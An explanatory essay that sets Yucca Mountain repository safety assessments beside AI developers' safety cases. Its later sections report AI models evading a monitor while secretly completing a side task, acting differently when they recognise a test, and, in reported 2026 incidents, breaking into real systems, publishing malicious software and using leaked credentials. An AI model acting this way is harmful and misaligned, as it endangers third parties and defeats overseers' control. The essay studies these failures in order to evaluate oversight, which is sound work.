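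The fixed water volume could hide a larger difference than the diet does. If the contaminated plume made up a tenth of the 3,000 acre-feet and the rest were clean, a household with a small well in the middle of the plume would drink water ten times as contaminated as the water in DOE's calculation.

In the regulatory scenario, the exposed person also never lives inside the controlled area, which may extend about 18 kilometers south of the repository. The Academy's committee saw no practical purpose in an exclusion zone larger than the repository, and no scientific basis for assuming that anyone could keep people out. If groundwater moved 10 centimeters a year, 85% of the technetium would remain undecayed when it reached a well 5 kilometers away, compared with just over half at 18 kilometers. For a radionuclide that moved with the water and had plutonium-239's half-life, the shares would be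 24% and 0.6%.

DOE's margin could absorb a tenfold error in either the diet or the dilution, but perhaps not several such errors together.

Kessler and colleagues defend assuming present-day technology by comparing three societies named after television families. The "Flintstones" are hunter-gatherers who cannot drill deep wells. The "Jetsons" would detect the radiation and could probably cure the cancers it caused. The "Waltons" face the greatest danger because they irrigate crops and drink from wells but cannot detect radionuclides. A rule that protects the Waltons should therefore protect the others.

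This is a good argument for assuming the Waltons' technology, but it does not support the diet in the Yucca Mountain rule. DOE's hypothetical person knows no more about radiation than the Waltons did but buys food as people in Amargosa Valley do now, whereas a rural family of the 1930s would have grown much more of its own.

### Misreading and politics

A dose of 0.02 mSv listed for the distant future is the dose a person would receive if they lived like a present-day resident, above the most contaminated water outside the controlled area. Once the assessment is finished, these conditions are easy to forget, and the dose is easy to mistake for a forecast for a real person.

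Specialists can also mistake these scenarios for forecasts. Kessler and colleagues describe the borehole as stylized and warn that analyzing an intrusion should not imply that one will happen. Yet they favor ending dose limits at 10,000 years partly because projecting today's behavior becomes less valuable over periods longer than recorded civilization. That is a sound objection to a forecast, but a fixed scenario used as a test does not become less accurate with time. People may reasonably care less about the test once they expect nobody to live that way. Kessler and colleagues' doubts about modeling the rock for a million years are a better reason to end the limits.

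The Academy's committee accepted that choosing the scenario is also a political act. It wrote that the choice would greatly influence whether the site could comply. In the preface to the published edition, the National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), the committee's chair acknowledged that there is "no sharp dividing line between science and policy". As an example of how much is open to choice, Pigford reported that some supporters of the simulations had suggested using the population of Las Vegas as the model for future residents.

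Someone has to decide whose way of life the standard protects, and EPA at least made that decision in public and gave its reasons. The committee wanted EPA to set the acceptable risk without knowing which exposure assumptions would go with it. The timing was less fair than that, because Congress had chosen the site and DOE had been calculating doses there for years before EPA issued its rule. Opponents had grounds to suspect that EPA had written the rule to fit the site, and the agencies could not easily prove otherwise.

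### Rules for the next site

In the summer of 2026, the single borehole and the present-day resident were still in the rules for Yucca Mountain, which apply only to that site. If the White House plan reported in July sends waste to another state, EPA's older general standard will cover the new site unless EPA replaces it. Under that standard, releases from human intrusion count toward the limits on total releases. Kessler and colleagues want to replace this approach to intrusion with a single borehole, drilled in search of any resource and connecting the aquifers above and below the repository.

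EPA could write that rule before anyone knew which site it would favor. But requiring every applicant to analyze a single borehole would treat a site beside an oil field like one in barren granite, which would remove a reason to avoid the oil field. Kessler and colleagues would restore the incentive by letting an applicant skip the analysis if it could show that accidental, undetected drilling was very unlikely. That would require estimating a probability that the Academy's committee said nobody could estimate. It would be simpler to count known resources against a site during selection, because that requires a geological survey but no forecast of what people will do.

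## The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board on the Yucca Mountain performance assessment

EPA and NRC wrote the rules for Yucca Mountain, and the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board reviewed DOE's science. Congress created the Board in 1987 as an independent federal agency. The President appoints its 11 part-time members from scientists and engineers recommended by the National Academy of Sciences. The Board reports to Congress and the Secretary of Energy at least twice a year. It cannot make DOE follow its recommendations (Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, 2002), and it has no authority over the license.

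### Heat, uncertainty and independent evidence

In December 1998 DOE published its Viability Assessment, a progress report on the site and the proposed design. After reviewing it, the Board concluded that the site still deserved study, but that DOE had no credible technical basis for a design in which the waste would heat the repository above the boiling point of water.

DOE expected heat from the waste to help by boiling water away from the tunnels and letting it drain through the cooler rock between them. The Board thought heat made the repository's behavior harder to predict. In a September 2000 letter, it pointed out that DOE's models gave conflicting results about the effect. DOE's seepage model used the water flow calculated for a point 5 meters above the tunnels, where the heat had driven a lot of water. It therefore predicted seepage into the tunnels at the hottest time, when the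 heat was supposed to keep them dry.

In January 2001 the Board told DOE that four tasks were essential for any recommendation of the site: quantifying the uncertainties and conservative assumptions in its performance assessment, learning more about how the waste packages corrode, comparing the hot design with a cooler one, and finding evidence of safety that did not come from that assessment.

The Board asked for the first of these because DOE had combined cautious assumptions with realistic and optimistic ones, so nobody could tell how cautious the final dose estimate was. DOE made progress on this, and the Board considered its supplementary analysis of July 2001 much better than the assessment published seven months earlier. But some results still changed substantially with each new version, which suggests that the earlier estimates of uncertainty had been too small.

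DOE made less progress on independent evidence. Its "safety strategy" was meant to add other arguments to the calculated dose, but most of them also depended on the performance assessment, so an error in the assessment could undermine them too. The Board suggested looking for metals that had survived in nature for a very long time, such as those in meteorites and in a rock called josephinite. By 2002, nobody had confirmed that any of these metals was a suitable analogue for the waste packages.

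The Board also wanted DOE to test the barriers differently. DOE's contractor had weakened or removed selected barriers one at a time and found that only the loss of the waste package pushed the dose above the limit. As at Forsmark, this method can make every other barrier look unnecessary. For two years the Board asked DOE to start with few barriers and add the others one by one to show how much each contributed, but DOE never did so systematically.

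The cooler design the Board had in mind would keep package surfaces at or below about 85 °C. DOE had corrosion data for that temperature but essentially none above 120 °C, and its packages could reach 165 °C. DOE's studies indicated that a cooler repository was feasible, but by January 2002 it had still not fully compared the two designs.

### The "weak to moderate" judgment

On January 10, 2002, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham notified Nevada that he intended to recommend Yucca Mountain. Two weeks later the Board sent him and Congress its evaluation. Board members had asked the same ten questions about 11 parts of DOE's work, including whether DOE had tested its models' predictions and considered alternative concepts. Considering the work as a whole, they then rated the technical basis for DOE's performance estimates "weak to moderate at this time", on a scale of weak, moderate and strong.

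These are some of the strengths and weaknesses they listed:

| Part of DOE's work | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Water above the water table | Average recharge over the last 10,000 years | Seepage rates and the properties of faults |
| Waste packages | Short-term corrosion data | Little data for hot conditions, and limited knowledge of how the metal corrodes over long periods |
| Spent fuel and other waste | Amounts and solubilities of radionuclides | Colloids and the fuel's metal cladding |
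| Groundwater below the water table | Chemical evidence on flow paths and travel times | Colloids and the properties of faults |
| Volcanoes | Probability of an eruption | What magma would do to the repository |

The Board counted DOE's estimate of the chance of an eruption as a strength, although the geologist Hodges had called such predictions absurd ten years earlier. Independent reviewers can evidently disagree about whether a quantity is predictable.

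The Board found DOE's estimates of groundwater travel times credible. DOE had calculated that if radionuclides that move with the water left the repository all at once, 10% would travel 18 kilometers south within about 2,000 years and 90% within about 30,000. Radiocarbon dating gave average ages of about 6,000 to 10,000 years for groundwater some 20 kilometers south of the mountain. This kind of check could distinguish between the two hypothetical aquifers with identical water levels. It doesn't cover plutonium, which can travel faster on colloids.

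If some radionuclides could travel to the well in 2,000 years, the rock alone could not keep them from reaching it during the first 10,000 years, which is why the containers mattered so much.

The Board wrote that there was "no fully satisfactory way of validating" the total system performance assessment, which at the time linked about 50 models and 1,000 parameters. It added that the assessment might never be able to show by itself that the repository was safe. But the Board declined to say whether Abraham should recommend the site, because that depended partly on how much uncertainty policymakers would accept. It also said that its limited confidence in DOE's estimates was not a judgment on the site, and that it knew of no single technical factor that would automatically rule out Yucca Mountain. Congress approved the site that July.

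### How dust could corrode a waste package

The outer shell of each package would be 20 millimeters of Alloy 22, a mixture of nickel, chromium, molybdenum and tungsten. The alloy resists corrosion because a protective film forms on its surface. The film is only nanometers thick, according to *Proceedings From an International Workshop on Long-Term Passive Behavior* (Sagüés and Di Bella 2001). DOE calculated that corrosion would not penetrate the shell for at least 10,000 years, but people have used metals with such films for only about a century.

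Corrosion of this kind needs liquid water. In its technical report of November 2003, the Board explained how liquid water could exist even on metal at 150 °C. While the repository was open, perhaps for 50 years or more, dust from the tunnel walls and the ventilation air would settle on the packages. Some of the dust is salt, which can absorb water vapor from the air until it dissolves, a process called deliquescence. DOE expected a relative humidity of about 20% in the tunnels at 160 °C. Many salts would stay solid in such dry air, but calcium chloride would turn into a concentrated brine.

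Brine is most dangerous in a crevice, such as the gap under a dust particle or beside a weld. Oxygen in the gap runs out and little more can get in, so the metal loses its protection. Dissolved metal reacts with water and makes the liquid acidic. Chloride then moves into the gap to balance the electric charge, forming hydrochloric acid, which attacks the metal's protective film. Once the liquid is acidic enough, corrosion can continue under conditions too mild to have started it.

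To find out when crevice corrosion would start, researchers compared two voltages:

*safety margin = voltage at which the film stops protecting the metal − voltage of the metal in the brine*

Crevice corrosion is virtually certain to start when the margin is below zero. In data from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the margin reached zero at about 140 °C in calcium chloride brine and at about 150 °C when the brine also contained nitrate, which normally protects the metal. DOE expected the packages to reach a peak temperature of 160 to 180 °C. The Board calculated that, as they cooled, the packages would spend 100 to 200 years at temperatures where the brine could exist and start corrosion.

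### The Board's warning and its reversal

On October 21, 2003, the Board wrote to DOE that the high temperatures "will result in perforation of the waste packages". It added that perforation was unlikely if the packages' surfaces stayed below 95 °C, and that DOE should not use the performance assessment to dismiss the problem.

Margaret Chu, who ran the DOE office in charge of the project, replied six days later. The Las Vegas Sun quoted her as saying that the data did not support "such definitive conclusions", because they depended on "extreme and unlikely environmental conditions". She promised that DOE would not dismiss the concern.

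DOE gave several arguments that the packages were safe. In its experiments, calcium chloride brine turned into a gas and a harmless solid within about 20 hours. The Board objected that the apparatus removed the gas immediately, which might not happen in a crevice, and that the metal samples had no crevices. DOE also expected nitrate in the dust to prevent corrosion, but its data suggested that nitrate might not prevent it above about 140 °C.

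DOE's third argument was a bounding calculation, which found that the packages would lose less than 1 millimeter of metal even if all the available chloride attacked them. The Board replied that DOE had spread the damage evenly over the surface, whereas crevice corrosion concentrates in small spots. Removing a 1-millimeter layer from the whole surface takes away as much metal as making holes through the full 20-millimeter thickness over 5% of it. DOE may have correctly bounded the amount of metal lost without bounding the number of holes.

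The Board was right about the calculation, but it was wrong about what the dust contained. DOE carried out new studies and presented them at a meeting in May 2004. That July, the Board withdrew its conclusion because the dust was unlikely to contain much calcium chloride, and little would form on the packages later. Corrosion from calcium chloride brines was therefore unlikely. The Board remarked that DOE's contractors had spent several years testing metal in a brine that the site's chemistry ruled out.

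Chu's objection was correct for calcium chloride. The Board's prediction failed because the Board was wrong about which salts would be present, and more careful voltage measurements would not have revealed that error. Still, DOE did much of the work that settled the question because the Board had raised it, according to the Board's *Report to The U.S. Congress and The Secretary of Energy* for 2004.

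### A second brine

The new studies also found that mixtures of sodium and potassium chlorides and nitrates can form brines at 200 °C or more. These salts would probably be in the dust. DOE still planned to leave corrosion by dust brines out of its assessment. It asked five questions: Could such brines form? Would they last? Would they be corrosive? Would they start localized corrosion? Would that corrosion get through the shell? A "no" to any of them would justify leaving the process out.

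The Board thought this approach was reasonable and held a workshop on it in September 2006. Two members, Ronald Latanision and David Duquette, described the results in comments attached to a letter from the Board's chairman, Garrick (2007). Participants seemed to agree that the brines could form but disagreed about much else.

Some of the experiments appeared to contradict each other. One group found localized corrosion at 160 and 220 °C, even in brine with a nitrate-to-chloride ratio of 7.4, although a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 had been enough to prevent it at 95 °C. Another group, working at 150 to 180 °C, found no localized corrosion, but the whole surface corroded by 1 to 10 micrometers a year. At the highest rate, the shell would last 2,000 years, but the packages would stay that hot for far less time. The first group had used sealed vessels that kept acid gases in, while the second had let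 the gases escape, and nobody knew which setup was more like a crevice in the mountain.

The speed of penetration was also in dispute. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, assumed that corrosion slows as it deepens:

*depth = constant × timeⁿ*

With n = 0.5, EPRI calculated a depth of about 5 millimeters after 200 years. At this slowing pace, corrosion would penetrate all 20 millimeters in 3,200 years. Experiments suggested that n was closer to 0.1, in which case corrosion would take about a thousand times as long to reach twice the depth, and the shell would be safe. Latanision and Duquette doubted that short laboratory tests could establish this. They noted that crevice corrosion seldom stops by itself in industrial equipment.

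The answers to the five questions may depend on one another, so requiring a "yes" to all five may offer less protection than it seems to. Suppose the answer to the first is "yes", and each of the other four has a 70% chance of being "no". If the answers are independent, the probability that all four are "yes" is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If all four depend on whether nitrate still protects the metal at 200 °C, the probability could be as high as 30%. DOE and EPRI relied on nitrate in several of their arguments, so the higher figure deserves some weight.

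Garrick also found it puzzling that DOE's assessment included localized corrosion caused by seeping water but not by dust. He thought DOE should include both, even if the effect on the dose was small, because the assessment would be more complete and credible.

### The license application

DOE still left the dust brines out of the performance assessment. Its contractors acknowledged in *Analysis of Dust Deliquescence for FEP Screening* (2008) that earlier calculations had relied on incomplete analyses of the dust and had omitted ammonium, a significant component.

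In September 2008 the Board commented on the assessment in the license application. It praised the work as possibly the most ambitious probabilistic risk assessment ever attempted, but many of its earlier complaints remained. The Board considered DOE's assumption that magma entering the repository would damage all 11,629 waste packages unrealistically conservative, while leaving out dust corrosion did not seem conservative. The Board therefore still found it hard to say how conservative the whole assessment was. It also saw no strong technical basis for DOE's statistical adjustment of its infiltration results.

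The Board was also concerned about the drip shields. In DOE's calculation for a future without disruptive events, no shield failed for 265,000 years, and more than 99% of the packages of civilian fuel stayed sealed for at least 500,000 years. But DOE had not analyzed how much the shields reduced the dose by making the packages last longer. The Board thought the shields might be hard to install in tunnels with deteriorating rock, and recommended building prototypes.

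The Board recommended either more experiments on the dust brines or a design that kept the waste packages below about 150 °C. With the cooler design, DOE would no longer have to predict the disputed chemistry.

### Why NRC staff reached a different conclusion

NRC staff nevertheless found in 2014 that DOE had met the requirements for the period after closure. DOE had revised its assessment and answered hundreds of requests for information since 2002, when the Board called the work "weak to moderate." But the Board's 2008 letter was about the same application that NRC staff reviewed, so new evidence explains only part of the difference between the Board's view and the staff's.

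The Board also asked how well DOE understood the repository, while NRC staff asked whether there was a reasonable expectation that the dose would stay below the limit. If the predicted dose is far enough below the limit, that expectation can be reasonable even if DOE does not understand the repository very well.

The highest mean dose DOE predicted for the first 10,000 years was 0.0024 mSv a year, compared with a limit of 0.15. The last column gives the mean for a reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that DOE's figure is far too low.

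| If DOE's figure is too low by a factor of | The dose would be | Mean dose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.024 mSv | 0.005 mSv |
| 100 | 0.24 mSv | 0.026 mSv |
| 1,000 | 2.4 mSv | 0.24 mSv |

The repository passes in the first two cases and fails in the third, so a regulator needs to know how bad the consequences of an error could be, as well as how likely the error is. The Board did not quantify the consequences. In November 2003 it wrote that widespread corrosion could have "substantial" implications for the repository's performance, but that nobody could yet say precisely how much the dose would rise.

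NRC staff were already considering consequences at the May 2004 meeting. They told the Board that nitrate and similar substances might protect the packages, and that if corrosion did occur, the small amount of salt and the limited area of exposed metal could restrict the release. The second point is relevant to estimating a dose but does little to show whether DOE can predict corrosion.

The Board and NRC staff also had different duties. The Board could recommend a cooler repository because its behavior would be easier to predict, while NRC staff had to decide whether the design DOE submitted met the rules, even if a better one was available.

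The Board did not think compliance was enough. It cited a December 2001 international peer review of DOE's assessment, which described an emerging consensus that understanding a repository matters about as much as showing numerical compliance. In 2000, the Board had complained that DOE planned no formal peer review before the site recommendation. Rodney Ewing, who had reviewed the performance assessments for both Yucca Mountain and the New Mexico plant, made recommendations about the licensing rules in *Standards & Regulations for the Geologic Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*.

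Anyone who shares the Board's view could reasonably criticize the rules. NRC already requires a technical basis for each model, so its staff could not ignore gaps in DOE's understanding. But they could accept a gap that seemed too small to push doses over the limit, while the Board could ask DOE to keep investigating it.

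## What the critiques imply for predictive claims in AI safety cases

Companies that build the most capable AI models also have to make decisions before anyone can observe the results, and some of them now publish safety cases or similar risk reports. They took the idea from older industries. The first formal safety cases were written for Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). People who write AI safety cases seldom mention waste repositories, so the parallels between the two fields are mostly inferences from separate literatures.

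### What an AI safety case predicts

The AI systems discussed here are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, use software and work through long tasks. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe three ways to argue that such a model is safe enough. A developer can claim that the model cannot cause catastrophic harm, that it will not use its dangerous abilities, or that safeguards will prevent the harm. Each claim is a prediction about what will happen when the model is used.

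| Prediction | Typical evidence | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | Low scores on dangerous tasks | Users get more out of the model than the testers did |
| The model will not do it | Good behavior in simulated situations | The model behaves differently in a real one |
| Safeguards will hold | Testers tried to get past them and failed | Someone finds a new way around them, or leaves them switched off |

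Buhl and colleagues give an example of a safety target in which the risk is unacceptable if the model has a yearly chance of one in 10 million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Nobody could show from experience that a model meets this target, because by the rule of thumb for geological records (3 ÷ T), it would take about 30 million years without such an event. A developer has to argue from tests and from an account of how the harm could happen, much as DOE did for its dose estimate.

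### The case for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The report covers only the risk that a model with access to an organization's systems might, on its own, tamper with those systems or with the organization's decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. It does not cover harm that people deliberately cause with the model. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had used nearly the same words about earlier models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

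Anthropic makes four main claims. It states some of the assumptions in the last column itself, and the others are inferences from its argument.

| Claim | Main evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usual training is unlikely to give a model dangerous goals that it pursues consistently | Earlier models showed no warning signs in wide use | Opus 4.6 is similar to them, and someone would have noticed the signs |
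| Tests of Opus 4.6 found no such goals | Simulated situations, study of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early use, outside tests | The model behaves in use as it did in the tests |
| Opus 4.6 could not have hidden such goals from the testers | It makes careless errors and usually failed when told to complete a side task secretly | The testers saw its best effort |
| Opus 4.6 cannot easily carry out ambitious harmful plans under monitoring | It has limited ability to reason without writing down the steps, and limited success on long software tasks | Someone checks what it writes and acts in time |

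To check that training did not reward a model for seeking power, Anthropic had the older Claude Opus 4.5 read the code of each training environment and rate the danger from 0 to 100. No rating exceeded 18, though the grader failed to run in a small minority of cases. This screening is useful, but it relies on one AI model's judgment of another's training, much as NRC's rule let DOE support one repository model with another.

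Anthropic called its argument somewhat weaker for harmful behavior that appears only in particular circumstances, and it assumed that rare forms it had not discovered might exist. This position is closer to EPA's "reasonable expectation" than to the definitions of validation that Oreskes and her coauthors criticized.

### Deployment as an open system

The argument that models of open systems cannot be verified applies to a released AI model at least as well as to a waste repository, because users write their own prompts, connect the model to other software and sometimes train it further. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's abilities after training it instead of specifying them in advance. They add that many businesses build products on another company's model, which the supplier may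 change without notice. A business could then have a safety case for a model that its product no longer uses.

Some users also look for weaknesses on purpose. In a September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) argued that the greater danger was that AI could let attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, rather than that it could write attack software in bulk. A test of whether a model can write a new attack program would not measure this greater danger.

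When testing how well safeguards resist attack, it is easy to overlook that they must be switched on to work. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No test of the filters could have shown what would happen in conversations that never passed through them, though their absence is not evidence that any contractor wanted a weapon.

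Buhl and colleagues deal with openness by requiring each safety case to state its scope, including who can use the model and which safeguards are in place. A claim with stated conditions is easier to check and to withdraw. Stating the scope helps less when it is very broad, as in their example of a model that anyone with a free online account can use for almost anything.

### What a low score can mean

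A model may fail a dangerous task because it is unable to do it, because the testers used poor prompts or tools, or because it behaves differently when it is being tested. All three explanations can fit the same score, just as two different aquifers can have the same water levels.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a small language model train faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that earlier runs had used whatever type of processor was available, which affected the scores. When Anthropic repeated the test on a fixed processor, Claude Opus 4.7's speedup rose from 35-fold to 51-fold, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 33-fold. In the transcripts, Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements, but its best attempts approached those of Opus 4.7. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 probably had the ability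 but used it less consistently, although the averages alone would have made it look less capable.

The best way to test whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to give it to some people and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial that did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

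That result could mean that the models didn't help, or that they helped but the trial was too small to detect it. Suppose it had two groups of about 76 people, and 20% of those without AI completed the tasks. A trial of that size would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time if AI raised the rate to 30%, and about 77% of the time if AI raised it to 40%. On those made-up figures, the trial is fairly good evidence against a doubling but weak evidence against a smaller benefit.

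The trial also provides little evidence about experts or later models. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced groups. That judgment is compatible with the trial's result because it concerns different people and a different model.

Even a good average over many tests can be a poor guide to a particular use. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Model 2, an internal model, was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on that index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and deliberately left out many general skills. Whatever the reason, developers cannot safely assume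 that two models with similar index scores are equally capable of a dangerous job.

Unlike rock, AI models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and Anthropic described it as the biggest challenge for its tests of Opus 4.6. To address it, the company gave the model real software tools, used scenarios based on real work, and ran most of the important tests both with and without suppressing the internal signals associated with suspecting a test. Anthropic judged the problem "adequately managed". Mythos 5 showed more awareness of being tested, but Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions.

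Anthropic supported its claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals by citing a test in which it told the model to complete a side task secretly while a monitor could read its reasoning. The model succeeded 18% of the time. Anthropic inferred that a model with a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". This inference is reasonable for a model that tries often, since the probability of three successes in a row would be about 0.6% if the attempts were independent. But a model that tried only once would succeed almost one time in five.

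Anthropic also tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. In one exercise, an automated auditor found the problem in 7 of 10 cases. If a model had a 10% chance of such a problem and an audit this good found nothing, the chance would fall to about 3%. This is useful evidence, but the models in the exercise were older and weaker than Opus 4.6, and a more capable model might be harder to audit.

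### Threats outside the list

Anthropic considered eight ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. For example, a model might weaken safety research, plant flaws in code for later models to exploit, or copy itself to outside computers. DOE's list of features, events and processes had the same purpose and the same limitation, since nobody can test for a process they have not thought of.

Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic used the same eight pathways in its August report. He thought the list was useful, but that ruling out eight threats did not rule out others. In his view, success against the eight would be informative about unexpected threats only if Anthropic had not specifically prepared for those eight. Hydrologists keep some data out of calibration for the same reason.

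Outside reviewers can find omissions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined another Anthropic argument, about AI that automates AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR pointed out that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards systematically from the start, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. They also object to definitions that count only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model with badly specified goals can cause much less harm than that, and they ask who decides when it becomes a hazard. A systematic search should find more threats than an informal one, but the history of flow models at Yucca Mountain gives little reason to expect it to find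 them all.

### Anthropic's forecasts and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic's risk ratings can be compared with what its models did, the way hydrologists audit groundwater forecasts. The ratings below come from Anthropic's own documents, including its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, except for the last, which comes from Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

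| 2026 | Rating or event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test, and nobody notices |
| February | Opus 4.6: "very low but not negligible" |
| April | Mythos Preview: very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Mythos 5: very low |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three break-ins, by Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and an internal research model |
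| August | Anthropic raises its rating to "low" and discovers the January break-in |

In a later assessment, Anthropic described all four incidents. The company had asked a model to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a connection open. Mythos 5 used the connection to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. The model then used a password or similar credential leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

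These incidents do not refute Anthropic's ratings, which concerned catastrophic sabotage, because the models stayed with the task Anthropic had given them and no catastrophe followed. Anthropic had warned in June that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goals, but it had not expected anything this serious. It later acknowledged that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

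The timing of the incidents is more troubling than the ratings. Anthropic's February argument relied partly on the absence of warning signs in earlier models and on monitoring of Opus 4.6's early use, yet Anthropic's records already included a break-in by a version of Opus 4.6. The Mythos 5 incident probably also preceded the June rating, because Axios reported that it occurred during tests before deployment. Anthropic does not draw this conclusion itself, but if it is right, the June forecast was wrong about severity partly because nobody had examined evidence the company already had.

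METR (2026) reviewed the February report and agreed with the rating, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. As far as anyone knows, there were no such incidents, but the January case shows that whether incidents are known depends on how hard people have looked.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and found six runs with break-ins. It later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare in Anthropic's records, provided that Claude is good at recognizing them.

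An average rate would be misleading, though. Six runs in 141,000 is about one in 23,500, but in Anthropic's simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The total number of tests therefore mattered much less than whether any included that situation. Anthropic had never tested a break-in exercise that had no solution within the permitted systems and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

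### Wrong inputs or a wrong model

Auditors of groundwater models try to separate errors in the model from errors in the modeler's assumptions about the future. Anthropic had a similar problem in explaining the break-ins. In July it attributed them mainly to the open connection and to the models' apparent belief that the internet was part of the simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

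Both explanations fit the original transcript, so Anthropic tested them by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changing what the model saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed separate copies of the model single results from the incident without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognize a real system.

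Opus 4.7 responded differently. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was authorized. When Anthropic added clues that it wasn't, the model attacked much less often.

Hydrologists cannot return an aquifer to an earlier state and change one condition, as these experiments do with a model. AI developers can sometimes resolve an ambiguity that would remain open for years in a groundwater study. They still have to interpret the result, since the reruns are simulations and a model may behave differently in them.

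Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took the harmful actions in about 30% of the simulated runs. Anthropic was unsure how well this result would carry over to real situations. It has since added similar exercises to its pre-release testing, but good results on them would be weak evidence about other surprises, because Anthropic designed the exercises after seeing this one. Its new real-time monitors reliably caught the behavior in tests, but that is also weak evidence about other surprises, because the tests were based on the known incidents. The two newer models had the lowest rates of biased reasoning on a separate evaluation that Anthropic kept out of training, which is more encouraging.

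### Margins that expire

Buhl and colleagues suggest leaving a safety margin between a model's measured ability and the level at which the model would become dangerous. Their example allows for a year of improvements from better prompts and supporting software, and for some additional training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

The margin between a model's test score and a dangerous level is the AI counterpart of a bounding calculation, but it shrinks as tools improve. Suppose a model scores 20 points below the dangerous level. If better tools add 10 points a year, the margin lasts two years, and if they add 30, it lasts eight months. DOE's margin below the dose limit could turn out to be wrong, but better tools or prompts would not shrink it.

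Anthropic can no longer rely on one such bound. It used to give models a set of research tasks, assuming that a model that failed them could not greatly speed up AI research. By June 2026, Mythos 5 had passed the thresholds on all but one. METR tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and also could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR judged, partly from trends and information supplied by Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Regulators should treat that judgment as a best estimate, not a bound.

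Repository designers can rely on the fact that waste cannot release more of an element than it contains. The nearest equivalent for AI is to limit what a model can physically reach. A model with no internet connection can't publish software there, however capable it is, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But the isolation was documented without being in place, so a safety case that relies on isolation should include evidence that someone has checked whether the model is connected.

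### Fixed scenarios that models can learn

A regulator could also choose a fixed scenario, as EPA and NRC did with their single borehole. For example, it might require every developer to run the same exercise, in which a connection has been left open by mistake. The regulator would not have to estimate how often such mistakes happen, and people could compare the results for different models.

Researchers at Anthropic already use case studies to find "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models", such as a model that alters records or hides a change in code. They report that the company has made substantial progress on its earlier tests for blackmail. The models may have become less willing to do harm in general, or they may have become better at passing these tests.

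Developers can train a model to do well in a published exercise, even without intending to, whereas publishing a drilling scenario does not change the rock. A regulator would therefore have to keep some scenarios secret and replace the others regularly. It would also be safer for the regulator to set assumptions about people than about the model. A rule can specify an attacker's budget and skill, as EPA specified a resident's diet, but how the model responds to that attacker is a matter of fact.

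### Outside assessors

Outside review has already changed at least one AI risk report. METR (2026) received two versions of the report on Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines of the second. The review also helped uncover the January break-in, because Anthropic found the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR. Similarly, the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's warning about dust led DOE to do new studies.

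After the incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

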